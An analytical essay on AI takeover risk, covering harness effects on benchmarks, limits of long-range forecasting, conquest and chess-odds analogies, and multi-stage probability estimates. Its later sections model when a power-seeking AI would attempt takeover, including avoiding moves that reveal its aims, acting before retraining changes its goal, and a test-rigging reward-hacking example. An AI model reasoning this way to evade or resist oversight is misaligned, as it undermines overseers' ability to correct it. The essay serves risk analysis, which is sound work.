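An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. Its overall ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, though OpenAI ran that test itself.

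An agent that learns on its fifth move that touching a blue square opens a door will still need that rule on its fiftieth. If the harness discards the agent's reasoning after each action, the agent may have to rediscover the rule or plan again from scratch. It would then use many tokens and perhaps change its plan, like Paglieri and colleagues' agent that planned at every step. The costs fit this explanation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

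TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. If the model was doing little or no reasoning, preserved reasoning can't explain most of the gain, and how the harness stores the game's history may matter more. The two harnesses differ in several ways, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributes.

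More memory doesn't help on every task. Sinha and colleagues improved some models' performance by deleting their earlier answers. In the running-total task, a model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, and anything else it keeps can cause new errors. In an unfamiliar game, though, earlier turns contain most of what the agent knows about the rules.

### Adaptation or preparation

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts harnesses with general features that any customer can use, but not ones that developers build for these games. A harness built for one game can fail on another. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness made by hand for it, but 0% on a game the harness's makers hadn't prepared for.

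Training can also prepare a model for a task, and that preparation is harder to detect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

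Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize has not publicly released 110 of its 135 games, including the 55 it uses for official scores. This makes it hard for a model to memorise their solutions, but the other 25 are public, and a developer can make as many similar games as it is able to and train a model on them.

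## How far ahead can anyone plan in an open world?

The rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden but don't change, so a player who has worked them out can plan to the end of a level. Nobody can do that with a market or a war. In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that unpredictability limits what any agent can gain from planning years ahead, however intelligent it is. They conclude that AI is much less likely to take control of the world than many people fear.

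### The case against very long plans

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They even accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. They doubt that it would be much better at this than people are. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The further ahead an agent tries to predict, the larger its errors become.
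2. At some distance, the best possible prediction is no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb, such as expecting average weather for the time of year. More intelligence or computation doesn't help beyond that point.
3. A strategy lasting years depends on predictions at that distance, so a brilliant strategist has little advantage over a competent one.
4. AI will have its largest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a design for a bridge. People can use AIs that do only this kind of work.
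5. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have to defeat people who have powerful short-term AIs of their own.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the contest with two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The human executive can follow an adviser's reasoning if it leads to a measurable benefit, such as the argument that selling a product at a loss will win market share. An AI executive might choose a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess, and the board would have to trust it for years before seeing any benefit. They doubt that boards would do this, or that such elaborate strategies would work when so much depends on chance.

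The argument fails if short-term AIs are too weak to defend their users. Barak and Edelman give two reasons to think these AIs would be strong enough. First, checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so people could use a complicated AI's ideas without trusting it blindly. Second, researchers might be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term AI and use them for short tasks.

Barak and Edelman also think that training on short tasks wouldn't usually produce long-term goals. Suppose an AI programmer earns a reward whenever its code passes a test, and later gets the job of writing the tests too. It could write a faulty test that loses it a reward now but makes later rewards easy to collect. They expect it not to, because its training rewarded each task separately. This argument was more reassuring in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, than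 it is now that agents complete software tasks lasting many hours.

### Weather forecasts and Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about prediction is weather forecasting. Technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still falls sharply further into the future. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasts become random about 15 days out because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow into large ones.

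A simple model, which isn't theirs, shows what skill can gain in a chaotic system. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e that doubles every d days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. It then stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

If the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown a hundredfold, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends that to about 20 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds less than a week. Barak and Edelman describe a stricter limit, a point beyond which no improvement helps at all.

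Forecasts of human affairs may leave more room for skill. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting events) predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Their accuracy presumably falls with distance too, but being able to forecast five times as far ahead is a large advantage.

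Barak and Edelman's other evidence is a table of the average scores that Swedish men in various occupations had earned on army entrance tests. The average for all men is about 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
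| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that executives and politicians make longer-range decisions than doctors, yet score lower on cognitive tests and generally earn more. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

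I don't think the table can support this conclusion. The test's highest score is 9, only two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could reach the level they ask for. Among executives, scores rise with company size, and those running the largest companies score almost the same as lawyers. That fits the opposite view that cognitive skill matters more as decisions get bigger.

Companies also choose executives for their experience, contacts and ambition, so the average score doesn't show how much better an executive would do with more ability. A better test would compare the results of companies whose executives have different scores. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. That is reasonable for differences between people, but it is little evidence about an AI far outside the human range.

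One reader of the essay also questioned which jobs are long-range. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it, while many executives focus on the next quarter.

### Are people already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that in many tasks people already make little error beyond what chance makes unavoidable, which they call irreducible error. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

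They consider chess an exception because it rewards fast calculation so heavily that a human working with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. They think few other tasks are like that. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that people can't tell from their own performance how close it is to the best possible. Human methods of predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and slowness had not held people back.

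The protein example is a good reason not to assume that a plateau in human performance is a natural limit. Elections may still be different, because their results can depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet, while a protein's sequence largely determines its shape.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that claims about what it can't do will then be moot. But better AI can't remove irreducible error, so the disagreement is about how much of the present error is irreducible.

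### What the forecasting tournaments found

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots compete against professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

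| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance. If the teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear more than 90% of the time. Four of the ten professionals were still ahead of every bot.

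Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition with hundreds of entrants. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the Hindustan Times notes that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI directly with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this two-year gap. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'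 predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges the weakness.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the benchmark gives forecasters the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A bot that copied the price would have scored well, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

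Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting hasn't failed so far, because disproving it would require bots to outperform the best people, not just match them. But it looks less safe than it did in 2025, because bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. The latest change is too small and uncertain to show whether they have stopped improving. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks AI is close to human performance, which he didn't think a year earlier, though he works with a company that builds forecasting bots. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls the prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years.

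### Questions the tournaments leave out

None of these results tests Barak and Edelman's claim about strategies lasting years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament concerned events between January and May.

Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know for 14 years whether the forecasts were any good. Forecasters can't learn much from feedback that takes that long to arrive, which is also why Kahneman and Klein distrusted expert intuition about the distant future.

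Choosing a strategy also requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a company is to gain customers if it cuts its prices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in late 2026 but were waiting for a new experiment to measure the gap.

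### Persuading people against their interests

The evidence on persuasion is harder to compare with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because many tests ask people to give up little or nothing. They cite a study in which some participants only said whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and others had to decide whether to give a £20 bonus to charity. Many people already give to charity without an AI persuading them. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and compare persuasion to getting a dog to give up a bone, where being much more intelligent than the dog doesn't help much.

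*AI Is Not Normal Technology* says the prediction has already been partly falsified. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 tailored its arguments to each person and was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models are probably more persuasive. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can get them to harm their own interests.

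The same article mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II, possibly encouraged by a chatbot. These people acted against their interests. But we can't tell from these cases how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a human manipulator would have been more effective.

An AI seeking power may not often need this kind of persuasion. It could pay people, or offer them something else they want, and get a great deal of help from them while they act in what they see as their own interests.

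### Adapting faster instead of seeing further

Limits on prediction apply to people and AIs alike. If nobody can see three years ahead, a fixed three-year plan is weak whoever makes it, and the advantage may go to whoever responds better to events. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter without predicting the weather, because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it. The main reply to Barak and Edelman is that their comparison with weather forecasting leaves out this kind of feedback. A forecaster only watches the atmosphere, whereas a strategist acts, sees what happened and acts again.

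The reply works only if short-range advantages accumulate. Suppose two sides compete in independent rounds, so neither has to look more than one round ahead, and one side wins each round with probability 52%. That side's chance of being ahead is about 66% after 101 rounds, 90% after 1,001 and over 99.99% after 10,001.

A small risk of a dead end can reverse this result. Suppose each round also carries a 1% chance that somebody catches the stronger side and permanently shuts it down. It would have a 36% chance of surviving 101 rounds but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,001. The stronger side also has to keep what it wins and have enough rounds to build a lead before its opponent learns to match it.

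Betting on prediction markets meets these conditions for a while. The Hindustan Times reported that the developer of a forecasting bot turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings, or one about every two weeks. A person might spend hours finding a wrongly priced market and working out what to bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Each win provides more money for later bets, and no bet has to be part of a long plan.

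The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had taken the easy money and similar AIs had begun competing for the rest. His return was also far from typical, ranking sixth in Kalshi's history. By comparison, the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. So short-range advantages can accumulate very quickly, but they can also run out long before the winner is rich enough to affect anyone else.

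Barak and Edelman could answer that people with short-term AIs would adapt faster too. This is a strong answer if people let their AIs respond without approval, but if a human has to approve each response, an opponent that doesn't wait can act several times during each review. Narayanan and Kapoor think this rarely matters, because people build narrow automatic controls for the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as running a nuclear reactor. Those controls work because engineers know beforehand what the reactor might do, whereas an intelligent opponent can look for a move the designers didn't foresee.

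### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes gained control of much larger societies without being able to predict much about them. Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo argues that a modest advantage in technology and experience can be enough for a takeover.

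Cortés kept his general aim but changed almost everything about how he planned to achieve it. The governor of Cuba had sent him to explore and trade, then in 1520 sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated its commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, and recruited most of the men. Weeks later, the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. He returned the next year with ships built for the lake around the city and a huge army of local allies.

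Pizarro relied more on preparation. He had made two earlier voyages down the coast, and he seized the ruler, a method Cortés had already used in Mexico. Afonso took Goa, lost it within months and recaptured it before the end of the year.

Critics of the comparison point to disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan between Cortés's retreat and his return, and killed the new Aztec ruler and a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and when Pizarro arrived, Atahualpa had just won the civil war that followed his father's death. The conquests of Mexico and Peru are therefore poor evidence of what a small advantage in skill can do against a healthy, united society. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with most of the same diseases as Europeans, but he captured ports rather than an empire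 the size of the Incas'.

Local allies are an equally important part of the explanation. Most of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so it is misleading to describe the conquest as 500 men defeating an empire. The allies make the conquest less impressive as a military feat but no more reassuring, because Cortés didn't have to persuade the Tlaxcalans to act against their interests as they saw them at the time, and the Spanish still ended up ruling the country.

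Choosing three famous successes also makes conquest look easier than it was. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The three cases show that an adaptive campaign can succeed without a complete plan, but estimating how often small forces succeed would require counting all comparable expeditions, including obscure ones that failed early.

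### Strategies that nobody planned

Companies also have to act for years in conditions they can't predict. Henry Mintzberg and James Waters, in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), defined a strategy as a pattern in what an organisation does over time, whether or not anyone intended it. A strategy is deliberate to the extent that the organisation did what its leaders intended, and emergent to the extent that the pattern formed without that intention.

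Suppose a bakery sets out to sell bread to restaurants. Few restaurants order any, but a café asks for cakes, then two more do, and three years later the bakery supplies forty cafés. Its intended strategy failed and another emerged, although the owner never planned more than a few months ahead.

Mintzberg and Waters thought perfectly deliberate strategies were very unlikely, because the leaders would need precise intentions, everyone in the organisation would have to share them, and nothing outside could interfere. They expected purely emergent strategies to be rare as well, because somebody usually intends something. Many strategies fall in between, including what they called an umbrella strategy, where leaders set general limits and let others decide what to do within them.

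Their work describes how strategies form but doesn't measure whether adaptive companies earn more than companies that plan in detail. It still counts against step 3 of Barak and Edelman's argument, where they assume that success over several years requires predictions several years ahead. The bakery's owner only needed to notice which orders were coming in and keep existing customers.

It also complicates their idea of a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of what it did. By that definition, the bakery may have had the goal of supplying cafés even though nobody there thought of it at the start. An AI that repeatedly took whatever extra money or computer access it could get might also have a long-term goal in their sense without ever having made a long-term plan.

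## Would an AI need a complete plan to take over?

If an AI could gain power by taking opportunities as they came, it would have no complete plan for an analyst to describe. People who ask how an AI would take over may therefore be looking for a plan that doesn't exist. Similarly, a bakery could end up supplying forty cafés without ever planning to, and its early records would contain no strategy for doing so.

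Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict the result anyway. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they extend their point about Stockfish to AIs acting in the real world. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for, even though its actions become harder to predict. A note uses chess to explain how someone can be sure of a result without knowing the moves that lead to it. The rules determine everything that can follow from a position, but no player can work it all out. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker one learns that they missed something in the position and should adjust their expectations about the game.

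### What the comparison with chess supports

The comparison with Stockfish is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody has described a route to takeover. How reassuring a failed search should be depends on how likely people were to find a route if one existed. Suppose an analyst initially gives a particular AI a 50% chance of being able to take over. If analysts would find an existing route only one time in ten, a failed search should lower that estimate to about 47%. If they would find it eight times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The first case is closer to playing Stockfish. The second may be closer to the truth for an AI of roughly human ability, whose options people can understand.

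Chess gives much less support to the prediction that the AI would succeed. People know that Stockfish will beat them because it has beaten players like them in an enormous number of games with the same starting position and rules. There is no comparable record of AIs trying to take over the world.

Stockfish also has complete information about the position and the legal moves. An AI seeking power would have to guess what people knew about it, how they would react if alarmed, and whether other AIs would help or oppose it. A chess program can play millions of practice games with no consequences for losing, and the adversary that beat KataGo learned by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of it. An AI could practise many useful skills this way, but it couldn't rehearse a takeover against the real world.

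Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still makes only one move at a time. Outside chess, a faster AI has an advantage because it can keep acting without waiting for its opponent to respond.

### How much material can a stronger player give up?

A chess game also starts with equal forces. To give a weaker opponent a chance, a strong player may remove some of their own pieces before the game, which is called giving odds. The amateur titotal, who had an estimated rating of about 1100, used odds to find out how large an advantage he needed against Stockfish 14. He played it at the highest setting on Lichess, where it had one second per move. By the Elo formula, his chance of winning an ordinary game was about one in 1.3 million.

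The table shows his results next to the forecasts of a reader who commented on titotal's post on the forum LessWrong.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | Reader's forecast of his chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Lost only 1 of 10 games | 1% |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses | 0.2% |
| Rook | About 20 losses before a draw, then about 30 more games before a win | 0.1% |

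By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39. Stockfish started without its queen, so it had 30. titotal exchanged pieces whenever he could, because the same lead counts for more on an emptier board. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, he led 27 to 18. Playing against Stockfish without a rook was much less of an advantage than playing against it without two bishops, although a rook is worth only one point less. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

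titotal was answering a comparison by Robert Miles, who had likened humanity's chances against an advanced AI to an amateur's chances against a grandmaster. He concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any amount of intelligence. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have such an advantage, and perhaps also the help of weaker AIs that they could control. He doesn't claim to know how large the advantage would have to be. Generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered, and he thinks secrets, betrayal and new technology all favour the more intelligent side.

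Many of the replies were about Stockfish, which chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best answer. When it is a queen down, it rates nearly every move as losing, and it won't play a slightly worse move to set a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid. One reader noticed that in lost endgames its king may run away from the other pieces to delay checkmate by a few moves, which makes the win easier for a human.

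A program built for odds games does far better than Stockfish. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela, was trained against a model of strong human players. One reader put its Lichess rating when playing without a queen at between 2000 and 2900, depending on the speed of the game. titotal's Lichess rating in rapid games was 1600. Even if LeelaQueenOdds is rated only 2000, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 9% against it, compared with the roughly 90% he scored against Stockfish.

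In November 2025, a related program played without one of its rooks against strong players at a club in Jerusalem, in long games with prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average official rating of 2166. A player rated about 2320 would expect the same 71% score in ordinary games against these opponents. The program moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

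Leela won by keeping positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes. The people who beat it simplified into endings they could win, and all of them played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player now needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in long games when Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

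titotal's basic point survives, since some players did beat Leela and any program must lose if it starts with few enough pieces. But his experiment greatly underestimated how much material a well-prepared program can give up. The reader's forecasts were just as wrong in the other direction. When the forces are unequal, even the winner is hard to predict, and people who know chess well can misjudge it by a factor of a hundred.

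The results also show that overcoming a large disadvantage doesn't require a complete plan. Leela had trained for this type of game and responded to whatever its opponents did. But it depended on judging those opponents correctly. It was configured for opponents good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allowed early draws, which weaker players accepted.

Other readers doubted that chess of any kind could settle the question. Anybody can learn to draw at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, because the game has so few possibilities. Chess allows more room for skill, and the real world allows far more, so these readers expect even a small advantage in intelligence to be decisive there. One reply was that the world is also much less predictable, so a more intelligent side might do better on average over many contests and still lose the one that mattered.

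### Multiplying the probabilities

Another way to estimate the danger is to list what would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in a 2022 report on power-seeking AI. He gave each of his six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AIs that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at powerful kinds of work | 65% |
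| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making such AIs safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

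Yudkowsky distrusts estimates of this type and calls the mistake behind them the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and got about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74%.

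Yudkowsky thinks people make mistakes when they estimate an outcome's probability by splitting it into stages. They judge each later stage by how likely it looks today, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have already happened. They leave out other ways of reaching the same result. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything seem unlikely.

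Multiplying the overall probabilities of each step can greatly underestimate an AI's chance of completing a task. Suppose a task has five steps, and a forecaster thinks an AI is equally likely to be good or bad at this kind of work. If it is good, it passes each step with probability 0.9. If it is bad, it passes each with probability 0.1. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. It is higher because an AI that has passed four steps is almost certainly good at the work, so its chance of passing the fifth is about 90%.

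Yudkowsky had accused the writer Jeff Kaufman of the same fallacy in his probabilities for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. Another participant recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, used the method all the time.

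The dispute resumed over a more recent estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, which Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises at length. The blogger gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut the AIs down after a near miss, and 80% that the AIs can then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6%, which the blogger considers alarmingly high.

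Harms objects that the second and third stages rely on some of the same remedies, so if ordinary training has failed, a better version of it is less likely to work. If the chance that better methods fail were 60% instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%. He also points to routes outside the five stages, including people who deliberately use a powerful AI to do harm. The blogger had given that route a separate 8%, more than three times his figure for the route he analysed in detail.

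The same mistakes can also exaggerate the danger. In Harms's example, someone splits the next hundred years into a hundred stages and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. A 1% risk per stage seems modest, but over all hundred stages it implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is sound if each probability takes account of the stages that have already happened. Errors arise when people misjudge those probabilities or leave out other routes to the outcome. A forecaster can check for these errors by imagining that every stage but the last has occurred, then asking whether the probability given to the last stage still seems right.

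### What retries and other routes change

Most items in these lists are not steps an AI could retry. If ordinary training makes AIs safe, for example, an AI cannot change that by trying again. Retries matter mainly for Carlsmith's fifth premise and the blogger's last stage, which concern whether AIs that seek power succeed. Retrying helps a lot there, as it did in the earlier five-step task, unless many failures are fatal.

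Having several routes helps in a similar way. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. But if all ten also depend on one condition, such as people failing to react in time, and that condition has a 20% chance of holding, the total falls to 8%. Estimating routes separately misses any obstacle they share, just as estimating stages separately can miss a shared reason for success.

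A long list of routes can therefore mislead as easily as a long list of stages. If each of thirty independent routes had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 96%, and few people would object to any single 10% estimate. But 96% would be far too high if the routes all failed for the same reason.

### When would an attempt be worth making?

Carlsmith's later framework addresses when an AI would choose to seek power. Under his definition, the AI must expect its plan to lead to takeover, which requires some foresight but not a complete plan. An AI that acquired more computing power because it expected this to make a takeover easier would meet this condition even if it had not decided what to do next.

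The framework also requires that the AI be able to find and carry out plans, and that its behaviour in that case come from planning. It must keep to a plan long enough for the plan to work. Takeover must be among the options it considers, and it must care about results far enough in the future. An AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month.

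Even then, it may have a better option. Carlsmith compares the AI's best takeover plan with the best thing it could do without taking over. A simple version of the comparison, which isn't his, uses four numbers. Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, after subtracting anything it dislikes doing along the way. F is the value of a failed attempt, B is the value of the best peaceful alternative, and p is the chance of success. Trying is worthwhile if pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, which means that

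p > (B − F) / (S − F).

If S is 100, B is 60 and F is 0, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success. Carlsmith discusses an AI that wants only to make one paperclip and might take over the world to be certain it had made it. Such an AI already has nearly everything it wants. If B is 99, it needs a better than 99% chance of success, so a small risk that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip should deter it.

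Carlsmith thinks older arguments for AI risk skip weighing the chance of success against the alternatives, because they assume an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success would be close to 100%, so even a slight preference for takeover would be enough for it to try. Such an AI wouldn't need a complete plan, because almost any route would work. If only a few routes are open and each may fail, the AI has more reason to prefer a peaceful alternative, and it has to choose its route more carefully if it does try to take over.

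An AI would need foresight mainly because of the consequences of failure. People who noticed a failed attempt could shut the AI down or retrain it, and they would watch other AIs more closely. That would be a dead end like those that defeated FF-Replan. Even if the AI improvised most of its actions, it would have to predict correctly which ones would reveal its aims, because it couldn't take those back.

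### Can an AI afford to wait?

A weak AI with a dangerous goal might avoid this problem by behaving well until it is strong enough to be sure of winning, but *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that waiting is risky too. Further training might change the AI's goal, or its developers might abandon it for a newer model. If the AI cares only about its present goal, it would lose its chance in either case.

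The essay suggests that the AI would compare how fast its chance of success is growing with how fast it is likely to lose the opportunity. Suppose the chance of success is 5% now and doubles every year. The table uses invented numbers to show the overall chance of success if the AI waits, for two yearly risks of losing the opportunity.

| Years of waiting | Chance of success when it acts | Overall chance, with a 40% yearly risk | Overall chance, with a 60% yearly risk |
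|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 8.6% | 2.6% |

Because the AI's chance of success doubles each year, waiting improves its position only if the yearly risk is below 50%. At 40% it does better to wait, but at 60% its position worsens every year, so if it is ever going to act, it should act immediately. An AI that expects to lose its goal anyway also gains less by staying peaceful, so by the earlier formula it needs a smaller chance of success.

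The essay concludes that the first attempt to take over may come from a much weaker AI than people usually imagine. It might be better than people at some tasks and worse at many others, with odd weaknesses like those of today's language models. That would make the attempt easier to defeat. The AI would try only if it realised that it would benefit from taking over and was confident enough of success.

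Commenters disagreed about whether a weak AI would choose between attacking and waiting. One pointed out that people with unusual goals rarely consider taking over the world. They trade, negotiate, seek legal rights or try to persuade others, and an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined might also find these methods better. The essay's author thought this was sensible. Another commenter doubted that AIs would have fixed goals to protect, in which case the threat of retraining would give them no reason to hurry.

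An early attempt might also be a mistake. One commenter expected some AIs to act too soon and others to wait too long, because nothing guarantees that the first dangerous systems will reason well about when to act. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave fairly rationally, but accepted that weaker ones would probably do something reckless first. The first commenter replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future goals, since its training may never have tested that ability.

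Failed attempts would help people only if they led to better precautions. People who work on AI governance call a harmful but survivable event like this a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* leaves open whether one would lead to such precautions. The blogger, an optimist, estimates a 60% chance that people would shut dangerous AIs down after a near miss. A failed attempt by a weak AI could also mislead people into thinking that later attempts would be as easy to stop.

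### A thousand plans at once

An AI might not commit to any one plan. A LessWrong commenter, who does not play chess, had heard that chess programs are easy to recognise because they seem to change plans from one move to the next, whereas a human player follows one or two lines of attack. The commenter expects a takeover to look similar. People need a simple strategy that everyone involved can remember, such as an amphibious invasion of northern France. Even a fairly weak AI has far more working memory, so its plan could be "1000 plans at once".

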